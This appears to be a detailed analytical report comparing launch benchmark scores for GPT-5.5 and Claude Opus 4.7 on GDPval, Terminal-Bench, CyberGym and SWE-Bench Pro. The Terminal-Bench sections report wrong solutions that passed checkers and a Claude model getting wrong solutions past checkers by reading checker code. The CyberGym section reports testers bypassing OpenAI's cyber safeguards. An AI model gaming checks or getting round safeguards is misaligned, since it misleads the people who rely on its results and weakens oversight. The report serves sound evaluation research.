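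Anthropic had cited GDPval-AA when it launched Opus 4.7, calling the model state of the art on it. Opus 4.7 held that position for a week. Each company cited the version of GDPval on which its own new model came first.

Chance could account for OpenAI's half of the contradiction, because 2.7 points are again less than one standard error. But the two results can also both be right, since they measure different things. Take 100 tasks on which GPT-5.4 matches or beats the professional 83 times and Opus 4.7 does so 80 times. A possible breakdown is this:

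| Which model matches or beats the professional | Tasks | Opus 4.7's work is better | GPT-5.4's work is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | 48 | 22 |
| Only GPT-5.4 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Only Opus 4.7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 61 | 39 |

GPT-5.4 scores higher than Opus 4.7 against the professional, but Opus 4.7 wins 61% of the direct comparisons between the two models. This would happen if Opus 4.7 failed slightly more often and did noticeably better work when it succeeded. The numbers in the breakdown are invented, but they reproduce both published results to within a fraction of a point without any disagreement between graders.

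The judge may also have contributed. A language model and a working professional can weigh polish against accuracy differently, and Claude's strength in the 2025 results was polish. *GDPval-AA v2*, on the wiki systems-analysis.ru, reports that Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 3 Pro for bias toward its own work, but that test wouldn't reveal a general preference for one style. In June Artificial Analysis replaced the single judge with a rotating panel. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current panel has one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

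The harness and the effort setting are also possible causes. Stirrup gives all models the same tools, while OpenAI may have run its own models with tools and prompts that suit them. On the April leaderboard, GPT-5.5 rated 1777 at xhigh effort and 1655 at medium, a wider gap than the one between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Effort alone is unlikely to explain Opus 4.7's position, because the model rated 1694 even with reasoning turned off, slightly above GPT-5.4 at xhigh. OpenAI doesn't say what effort setting it used for Opus 4.7, and a low one would have lowered the model's score in OpenAI's table.

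The June revision also allows a rough check on the human comparison. Artificial Analysis (2026) fixed human performance at a rating of 1000 and put GPT-5.5 at 1531. By the formula, which counts ties as half-wins, GPT-5.5 should win about 95% of comparisons with human work. OpenAI's figure is lower, at 84.9%, even though it counts ties as full wins. The panel may rate machine-made work more favorably than OpenAI's graders did. The formula may also be unreliable over so wide a gap, and the new version allows models 250 steps per task, up from 100. Artificial Analysis has since moved the scale again, so ratings from different versions can't be compared.

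### What the test leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues call their dataset a "limited, initial cut" of knowledge work. It excludes manual labor and tasks that need a lot of unwritten know-how, personal data, a company's own software or communication with other people. These exclusions cover much of what lawyers and nurses do each day.

The tasks that remain are unusually clear. Expert graders rated 89% of the requests as well specified, and the band's technician is even told which way to number the speakers. In an office, finding out what the client wants can be a large part of the job. The researchers tested how GPT-5 handles vaguer requests by cutting them to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the reference files or what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it failed to work out the missing context. OpenAI has published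 no such test for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, and the lead could grow, shrink or reverse on vaguer requests.

GDPval also gives the model only one try. The model can't ask a question, show a draft or respond to criticism, so one that takes correction well gets no credit for it.

GDPval counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing work most often called it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of it bad or worse, including roughly 3% rated catastrophic, a category for things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The launch table has no such breakdown for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, so readers can't tell which model makes the more dangerous mistakes.

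The 2025 paper does offer a way to translate the scores into working time. It assumes that a professional lets the model try once, reviews the result and redoes the task by hand if the work isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the chance that the work is good enough, and H is the time the task takes by hand. On the 220 tasks, R averaged 109 minutes and H averaged 404 minutes. If a professional accepted all work that wins or ties, and both models' work took equally long to produce and review, GPT-5.5's 4.6-point lead over Opus 4.7 would save about 19 minutes per task. The estimate leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake the reviewer misses, which Patwardhan and colleagues note can be very high in some fields.

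## Terminal-Bench 2.0: the same tasks under different harnesses

GPT-5.5's 13.3-point lead on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is the largest of the four gaps that drew the most attention. A program checks every result, so a grader's preferences can't affect the score as they can on GDPval. But OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own model, with different settings and probably in different harnesses. On this test, such differences have changed a single model's score by more than 20 points.

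### A task and its limits

Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a research nonprofit, led work on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It launched in November 2025 with contributions from nearly 100 developers, according to Snorkel AI (2025), a contributor. Its 89 tasks include software engineering, security, scientific computing and games.

Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* reproduces one of the tasks. The agent gets a folder of Yelp reviews and has to train a text classifier on them with fastText, a program that learns to sort texts into categories. The classifier, saved as `/app/model.bin`, must take up less than 150 megabytes and reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on a private set of similar reviews. A classifier that stores more words and phrases tends to be more accurate but takes up more space, so the agent may have to train several versions, each of which takes time. A classifier that exceeds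 the size limit fails, however accurate it is. In *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), only 5% of attempts at this task passed across all the agents tested.

Every task has its own limits on time, processors and memory, which the task writers set based on what they had used themselves. When the time runs out, the checker grades whatever is in the container. Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of the timed-out attempts still passed.

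### The two set-ups

| | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 82.7% | 69.4% |
| Tester | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Harness | Not named, probably Codex CLI | Terminus-2 |
| Thinking | xhigh effort | Off |
| Attempts per task | Not stated | 5 |
| Processors and memory | Not stated | The specified amount guaranteed, up to three times as much allowed |

OpenAI did not name its harness in the GPT-5.5 announcement, but there is good evidence that it was Codex CLI, the command-line version of the company's coding tool. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic noted that OpenAI had used a "specialized harness" for GPT-5.4's score of 75.1%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 76.0% on version 2.0 in Codex CLI, close to OpenAI's figure, but only 55.1% in Terminus-2.

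Under a time limit, turning off Opus 4.7's thinking may not have lowered its score. Vals AI ran an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, both ways in Terminus-2, and it scored 58.4% without thinking and 53.9% with it. The difference of only four tasks could be chance, but it gives no reason to believe that thinking would have raised Opus 4.7's score. Anthropic also had a strong incentive to pick the better setting.

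### Anthropic's reruns of GPT-5.4

Several testers ran GPT-5.4, the predecessor of GPT-5.5, on version 2.0, and their results differ widely.

| Source of the GPT-5.4 score | Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Snorkel AI | Codex CLI | 76.0 |
| OpenAI | Not named | 75.1 |
| Anthropic | Codex CLI | 68.3 |
| Vals AI | Terminus-2 | 58.4 |
| Snorkel AI | Terminus-2 | 55.1 |

Anthropic's figure is 6.8 points below OpenAI's, a difference of about six tasks, although both companies probably used the same harness. Anthropic doesn't report the reasoning effort for its run. Lower effort, slower responses or tighter memory limits could each explain a difference of this size. Anthropic used OpenAI's higher figure in its own launch table, so the rerun did not make Mythos Preview look better there.

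Anthropic then reran the test with the task repairs that later became version 2.1 and a four-hour time limit, about four times the usual allowance. GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3%, and Mythos Preview from 82% to 92.1%. Because Anthropic made both changes at once, its results don't show how much each contributed. For GPT-5.4, the extra time probably mattered more than the repairs, since its score in Codex CLI rose only 1.3 points from version 2.0 to 2.1, according to Snorkel AI.

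Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.4 also varied with the test conditions. It was 6.9 points in Anthropic's launch table, which used OpenAI's score for GPT-5.4. It grew to 13.7 points when Anthropic ran both models under the standard limits, and to 16.8 with the repairs and four-hour limits.

The harness can change which of two models scores higher. In Snorkel AI's figures for version 2.0, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI led Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, by 18.0 points. When both models ran in Terminus-2, Opus 4.6 led by 7.8 points.

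### Why slow responses lose points

Suppose a task has a 30-minute limit and takes 40 commands to solve, each of which runs for 10 seconds. If the model takes 20 seconds to write each command, the agent finishes in 20 minutes. If it takes 50 seconds, the agent has run only 30 commands when time runs out, and it fails a task it was on course to solve. A model can be slow because it thinks for a long time before each step or because the server is busy. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview through its production API to account for this. OpenAI did not publish response speeds for its research environment. If its servers there were faster than those its customers used, GPT-5.5 had time for more steps than it would have in ordinary use.

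Running out of time is a common way to fail this test. On version 2.1, which kept the same kind of time limits, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of all failed attempts ended in a timeout. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI, Google's harness, though different models ran in each.

Buchanan and colleagues then gave the models up to 32 times the standard time limit. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, and the extra time closed most of that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex mainly made these models faster, and with enough time they could solve most of the same tasks in Terminus-2.

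The 82.7% and 69.4% scores each combine speed and problem-solving ability. Whether speed should count depends on what the score is for. A programmer who waits at the screen benefits from a fast agent, while one who leaves the agent running overnight may not care how long it takes.

### Memory and processors

Anthropic began its study of computing resources because its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its server set-up, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the specified memory, while the leaderboard's hosting provider tolerated brief excesses.

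Anthropic tested one Claude model in one harness at six resource levels, from strict enforcement of the specified amount to no limit. The share of attempts that crashed fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% when containers could use three times the specified amount, and to 0.5% with no limit. The score barely changed up to the threefold allowance, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost four points while the crash rate fell by only 1.6 points, so the extra memory was now helping the model solve tasks.

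In one task the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing a large collection of data-science software, which works with generous memory but can make the container run out of memory under a tight limit. Other models write the mathematics themselves in a few lines of basic Python and don't need the extra memory. A tight limit therefore favors the second approach.

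Anthropic advised readers to doubt leads of less than three points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. GPT-5.5's lead is far larger, and hardware alone is unlikely to explain it. But Anthropic ran Opus 4.7 under the threefold ceiling, and OpenAI has not said what ceiling, if any, it used. Without one, GPT-5.5 could have gained a few points.

### Both models in one harness

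At least two testers have since run GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the same harness. Terminal-Bench's developers did so for their official version 2.1 leaderboard, and Vals AI did so on versions 2.0 and 2.1.

| Tester and version | Harness for GPT-5.5 / Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 (%) | Opus 4.7 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's launch table, 2.0 | Probably Codex CLI / Terminus-2 | 82.7 | 69.4 | 13.3 |
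| Vals AI, 2.0 | Terminus-2 / Terminus-2 | 73.2 | 68.5 | 4.7 |
| Vals AI, 2.1 | Terminus-2 / Terminus-2 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 7.9 |
| Terminal-Bench, 2.1 | Terminus-2 / Terminus-2 | 78.2 | 66.1 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench, 2.1 | Codex CLI / Claude Code | 83.4 | 69.7 | 13.7 |

GPT-5.5 leads in every row, but the shared harness usually narrows the gap. The 4.7-point gap probably understates GPT-5.5's lead. In that run, GPT-5.5 took an average of 38 minutes per task, compared with 11 for Opus 4.7. It took only seven minutes in the version 2.1 run that Vals AI reports in *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, so slow responses may have lowered its score in the earlier run.

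On the official leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 5.2 points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex CLI. If that difference is due to the harness, about eight points of OpenAI's 13.3-point launch gap remain, which matches the gap in Vals AI's version 2.1 runs. The models thus probably account for about three-fifths of the launch gap. This estimate is rough, because the shared-harness gaps range from 5 to 12 points and even the largest is only 1.8 standard errors by the formula used earlier for the launch scores.

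But customers don't usually work in Terminus-2. When each model ran in its own company's coding tool, the gap was 13.7 points, slightly more than OpenAI reported. OpenAI's figure is therefore a reasonable guide for someone choosing between Codex and Claude Code for this kind of work, but it overstates the difference if they plan to use either model in a third company's software.

GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 was also much larger in Terminus-2 than the 7.6 points in OpenAI's table. For Terminus-2 on version 2.1, Snorkel AI reported 54.8% for GPT-5.4, and the official leaderboard lists 78.2% for GPT-5.5, a gain of 23.4 points. Speed is a likely reason, since the time limit accounted for most of the points GPT-5.4 lost in Terminus-2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 on this test.

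Scores can differ between runs even with the same model and harness. Vals AI scored GPT-5.5 at 57.3% in Codex on version 2.1, 26 points below the official leaderboard's score for the same combination and 19 below its own score for GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2. Vals AI doesn't explain the differences, but its Codex run took about half as long per task as its Terminus-2 run, which would fit a lower effort setting. Epoch AI notes that some harnesses set or adjust the reasoning effort in ways a tester can't correct.

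GPT-5.5's score also varies in other reports. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists 88.0% on version 2.1 as measured by OpenAI, and about 81% as measured by Anthropic with a simpler harness called mini-SWE-agent. The 58.3% in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* comes from 36 tasks, so its standard error is about eight points.

### Faulty tasks

Agents sometimes failed because the task was faulty. Version 2.1, released on 6 May 2026, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Users reported many of the faults, most notably the Chinese AI company Z.ai, whose own corrected edition of the benchmark contributed to 11 of the repairs (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

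Buchanan led the work on version 2.1, and she and her colleagues used AI agents to search for faults in the tasks. One agent collected user reports and records of earlier attempts, a second proposed a diagnosis and a repair, and a third ran the reference solution to challenge the diagnosis. Human maintainers made the decisions, and the agents needed that supervision. The published accuracy figures imply that the agents flagged 20 of the 28 tasks the maintainers repaired, along with 15 they left alone.

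In 16 of the 28 tasks, the tests didn't match the instructions. One task is to write a program that works in both C and Python. Its pass rate, averaged over all agents, rose from 5% to 80% after the maintainers corrected the tests. Twelve tasks had broken because an external dependency, such as a software package or web page, had changed. In eight, the computing resources were too limited or the environment was otherwise unsuitable. Some tasks had more than one fault.

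A repair could also make a task harder. In a typesetting task, a fault had left the checker without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong results. The pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

The repairs helped some agents much more than others. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12.1 points, while GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI gained 1.3, which cut GPT-5.4's lead from 18.0 points to 7.2. The overall order of the 19 agents changed little, and none moved more than three places.

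There is no sign that faulty tasks created GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7. In Vals AI's runs, Opus 4.7 scored 68.5% on both versions of the benchmark, while GPT-5.5 gained 3.2 points.

### Wrong solutions that passed

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for wrong solutions that the checker had accepted. He took passing attempts from eight leaderboard entries and replayed the agent's recorded actions to rebuild each container's final state. He then compared how the agent's solution and the reference solution behaved on further inputs. Of 147 replayed attempts, 142 passed the official checker again. Four of these, from three entries and two tasks, were wrong.

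One of the two tasks is to write a program that draws random numbers from a given probability distribution. The checker tests the program only on the standard normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve, so a program that gives wrong results for lopsided distributions can still pass. Version 2.1 changed this task's instruction and reference solution but not the checker, and it fixes none of the four wrong passes.

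Four in 142 is 2.8%, but this is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Rajan examined only 22 tasks, and he chose most of them because their tests covered few of the stated requirements, which would raise the rate. His method can also miss errors, and AI models made the final judgments. Even if 2.8% of GPT-5.5's passes were wrong and all of Opus 4.7's were right, GPT-5.5's score would fall by only 2.3 points.

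### The version now in use

Testers have largely moved on from both versions because the best models now solve nearly all the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4%. In version 3.0, Terminal-Bench's developers replaced the old tasks with 74 harder ones. The best models initially solved about 34% of them.

Version 4.0 followed with 66 tasks. The developers removed eight tasks, two of them because solutions were public, and fixed 19 others. They also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit. According to their announcement, *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, leading models now rarely or never run out of time, so a slow response lowers a model's score much less than it did in April. Testers must now rerun their models when the first digit of the version number changes, but only have to regrade old attempts when the second digit changes.

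The current version is 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks with updated checkers. Rajan had a Claude model try to get wrong solutions past the checker on 62 of the tasks. It succeeded on two, and only when it could read the checker's code.

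## CyberGym: reproducing known software flaws

On CyberGym, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, GPT-5.4 79.0% and Opus 4.7 73.1%. If OpenAI ran the whole test, GPT-5.5 solved about 131 more tasks than Opus 4.7, far more than chance would explain. But Anthropic says it tried to make Opus 4.7 worse at this kind of work, so the gap partly reflects a safety decision.

### From a description to a crash

The original benchmark, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,507 flaws that developers had already fixed in 188 open-source projects, such as the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs to find ones that make them fail. They are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes parts of memory that it shouldn't.

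The model gets a program's source code from before a flaw was fixed, and a description of the flaw, typically 24 words long, that gives its type, cause and rough location. It has to produce an input, such as a file, that triggers the flaw. In one task, an image program goes wrong when a block of data in a file is shorter than expected, so the model has to make a file with such a block. The median codebase has about 390,000 lines. The model can run the program on its input, read the error messages and try again. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

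The checker runs the input on the versions of the program from before and after the fix. Both versions contain extra checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. The input succeeds only if it crashes the old version but not the fixed one. An input that crashes both has probably hit a different flaw. This happened 759 times in the 2025 experiments, and some of the crashes revealed flaws that nobody had reported.

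Flaws are much harder to reproduce without the description. When Wang and colleagues withheld it, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, reproduced only 3.5% of them. A CyberGym score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model finds unknown flaws, although the two abilities may be related. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on CyberGym, and when the researchers ran both models on 431 current projects, GPT-5 found 22 new flaws and GPT-4.1 found seven.

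Triggering a flaw is also only an early step in an attack. CyberGym doesn't test whether agents can repair a flaw, or exploit it to gain something useful to an attacker, such as control of the program. Its successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), has 920 flaws and also tests whether agents can find and repair them.

The best score in Wang and colleagues' experiments was 22.0%. By April 2026 the leading models were close to the practical maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and says the maximum is probably below 95%. The instructions don't make it very clear that only the described flaw counts, and leading models crash the program in more than 95% of tasks when any flaw counts. So part of GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 may come from targeting the described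 flaw more consistently, not from greater skill at causing crashes.

Memorization is harder to assess. Wang and colleagues compared four older models' results on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff, and found no statistically significant difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, solved 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. But the newest flaw in the set dates from April 2025, so this check doesn't work for models trained on later data, as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 probably were.

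### Anthropic's attempt to weaken Opus 4.7

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.7, it said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to weaken them while leaving other skills intact. Developers normally try to raise every score in a launch table, and no other row of OpenAI's table is known to involve a deliberate reduction.

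The scores fit Anthropic's account. Opus 4.7 gained 10.9 points over Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro but scored 0.7 points lower on CyberGym. However, Opus 4.7 also did worse than its predecessor on BrowseComp and MRCR, which don't test security, so the scores don't prove the account. Anthropic has not published a score for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 8.7 points it explains. The blog jcmunera calls the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview "intentional", but Anthropic said only that it had experimented, not that the experiment had worked or accounted for the whole gap.

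For someone choosing between the two public models, it may not matter whether Anthropic intended Opus 4.7 to score lower. But the gap is poor evidence that Anthropic was behind OpenAI in cyber skills, especially as Mythos Preview had scored 83% two weeks before GPT-5.5 came out. Anthropic seems to have continued the policy with later models. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 is weaker at cyber offense partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training.

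### Safeguards and settings

Safeguards can lower a score too, because a task the model refuses counts as a failure. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests and can also run separate software that detects and blocks them. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with software to block prohibited and high-risk cyber uses, but didn't say in its launch announcement whether the software was active during the CyberGym run.

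Anthropic's other documents give conflicting evidence about whether safeguards were active when it tested Opus 4.7. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic says that its evaluations include safeguards unless it states otherwise. In the Opus 4.8 card, however, it says that model was "operating without safeguards" in its cyber tests and compares the results with its predecessor's, so it may have tested Opus 4.7 the same way. Even if safeguards were active, they can have lowered Opus 4.7's score by at most 26.9 percentage points, since it solved 73.1% of the tasks.

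OpenAI also doesn't say which safeguards were active when GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. The model is trained to refuse clearly harmful requests, and in ordinary use a monitor checks conversations about cybersecurity and blocks high-risk answers. The monitor was probably off during the launch tests, because OpenAI ran them in a research environment, but the company doesn't confirm this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company also gave some outside testers a version that refused fewer cyber requests. It doesn't say which version produced the launch score.

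If both companies tested without blocks, their scores measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer would get. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber give verified security professionals fewer restrictions.

Other settings have had large effects on scores in this test. GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning on a 300-task sample. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, did badly partly because it kept stopping to ask for confirmation when there was no user to answer. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with its usual thinking mode off, though the model had a tool for thinking between steps. If Anthropic did the same with Opus 4.7, its settings were quite different from the xhigh effort OpenAI chose for GPT-5.5.

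The clearest example is Anthropic's change of harness parameters, which raised Opus 4.6's score from 66.6% to 73.8%. If the old parameters had lowered Opus 4.7's score by as much, it would have scored about 66%, and GPT-5.5's lead would have been almost 16 points instead of 8.7. Another improvement of the same size in Opus 4.7's score would have cut the lead to 1.5 points. Jcmunera also lists GPT-5.4 at 66.3%, 12.7 points below OpenAI's figure, but the origin of the 66.3% is unclear.

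### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, so its results are a useful check on CyberGym.

In AISI's shorter tests, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. The longer tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack takes many connected steps. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. Models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the harder short tests and 100 million on the ranges.

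AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. OpenAI's system card gives AISI's pre-release results for GPT-5.5.

| AISI test | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
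| Expert-level short tasks, success per attempt | 66.7% (± 15.9) | 73% | – |
| "The Last Ones", completed attempts | 1 of 10 before release; 3 of 10 in later report | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower", completed attempts | 0 | 0 | 3 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 and the early version of Mythos Preview performed about equally well. The 6-point difference on the short tasks is well within the margin of error, and AISI's own reports show that both models completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. This agrees with the near tie on CyberGym.

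The newer version of Mythos Preview did better on both ranges. Its lead on "The Last Ones" is not conclusive by itself, because two equally good models would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower". The early version got stuck in the office-network part of that range, so its failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

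The short tasks have become too easy to separate the two models. AISI estimates that six of its tasks would take an expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. AISI says its longest tasks, at 12 hours, are too short to show where either model's reliability drops.

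Epoch AI compared the models on about 15 cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview well ahead in developing exploits. It estimated that the version Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing participants was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, compared with about three months for GPT-5.5. The 90% ranges, 3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months, overlap somewhat. Epoch AI attributes much of the confusion about the two models to tests of the early version of Mythos Preview and to benchmarks on which scores were close to the maximum. Newer tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, require working exploits and show larger differences.

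GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview, however, on CyScenarioBench, a difficult set of long attack tasks from the security company Irregular. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 29.2%. GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 9%, yet it trailed GPT-5.5 by just 2.8 points on CyberGym, so CyberGym probably understates differences between strong models.

AISI's ranges are easier than most real targets. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but that the tests don't show whether it could break into well-defended ones. OpenAI reports that AISI reached a similar judgment about GPT-5.5.

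### Two release decisions

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI gave paying subscribers GPT-5.5, which has nearly the same CyberGym score. Neither company based its release decision on these scores.

Anthropic was mainly concerned about Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting unknown flaws without human help. In one test, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, with some of the browser's defenses removed. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded reliably. Anthropic argued that these skills would also help attackers if everyone had access to them, and it wanted defenders to benefit first. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for managing severe risks, did not require the restriction.

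Opus 4.7 was part of the same plan. Anthropic wanted to try its new blocking software on this less capable model and learn from real use before releasing models as strong as Mythos Preview more widely.

OpenAI judged GPT-5.5 by its Preparedness Framework, which has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model is Critical if, for example, it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI let GPT-5.5 search for flaws in widely used software, including browsers, for days at a time. The model found credible memory errors but did not produce a complete exploit on its own. OpenAI said the model was weakest at judging which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could control. It rated GPT-5.5 High, and its framework allows High models to be released with sufficient safeguards.

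OpenAI also argued that such capabilities would spread anyway, and that the best response was to get them to as many defenders as possible. It restricted certain uses instead of the whole model. Ordinary users could use GPT-5.5, but the monitor was supposed to stop them from searching for flaws on a large scale or chaining exploits, which OpenAI reserved for verified users.

That approach depends on the safeguards working. Before the release, AISI took six hours of expert effort to find a way around them that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and reported that the final version blocked all the serious bypasses other outside testers had found. AISI could not confirm that the changes worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

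OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview are easier to reconcile if Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits, as Epoch AI concluded. Skeptics of Anthropic's caution pointed out that GPT-5.5's release had not led to a cyber catastrophe. That is weak evidence of what would have happened if anyone could have used Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 came with safeguards and was probably worse at writing exploits.

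The skeptics have a better case on finding flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI notes that the surge in flaws reported by Project Glasswing participants may be partly due to the money spent looking for them, since Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

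## SWE-Bench Pro and the memorization footnote

SWE-Bench Pro is the only one of the four closely watched tests on which Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5. OpenAI listed Opus 4.7 at 64.3%, GPT-5.5 at 58.6% and GPT-5.4 at 57.7%. On 731 public tasks, that comes to about 470 solved tasks for Opus 4.7, 428 for GPT-5.5 and 422 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 by only six or seven tasks, which could easily be chance, while Opus 4.7 had gained about 80 over Opus 4.6. OpenAI, which had urged other developers to adopt this test two months earlier, marked the row with an asterisk and a footnote about memorization.

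### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the standard coding test of the time, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Verified was a repaired version of the original SWE-bench, a 2023 test with 2,294 tasks that a program collected from 12 Python projects, with no human check. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) mentions a task in which the model had to match a 19-word error message that the instruction never gave. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the original tasks and kept 500 for Verified.

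The review missed many faults. For the February announcement, OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Most often, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the instruction, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests covered more than the instruction described. One instruction describes a single bug in the algebra program SymPy, but the tests check fixes for three.

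The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of Verified, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Kan and colleagues note that Mythos Preview later improved on that score by 10% or more, which puts it above 83.6%. Either the engineers were too pessimistic about some of the tasks, or the model had information missing from the instructions.

OpenAI had already seen GPT-5.2 use such knowledge. The tests for one task from the web framework Django require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instruction doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added the parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and OpenAI traced this to Django's release notes. Remembering the parameter's name from its training data was enough for the model to get past an unfair test, so it didn't have to remember the reference fix.

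To find out how common memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in Verified. GPT-5 was given the reference fix and had 15 turns per task to draw out details. A judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and for the worst cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the details first. All three models had memorized some of the material. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by one fix and quoted a comment from that fix word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another fix from the task's label alone.

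On SWE-Bench Pro, the same procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete reference fix word for word. This was OpenAI's main evidence that Pro was the better test, but it is limited evidence about April's models. A model may use memorized material while working on a task even if GPT-5's questions didn't elicit it. The tested models were also older. Kan and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 as the product of OpenAI's first scaled-up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, since GPT-4.5. GPT-5.5 may therefore have memorized material that GPT-5.2 had not.

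### How SWE-Bench Pro tries to prevent memorization

Scale AI took the 731 public tasks from 11 open-source projects with strong copyleft licenses, such as the GPL. Anyone who distributes software built on copyleft code must release their own source code on the same terms. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, the company chose these licenses to reduce the risk of contamination, reasoning that AI developers would prefer to keep such code out of their training data.

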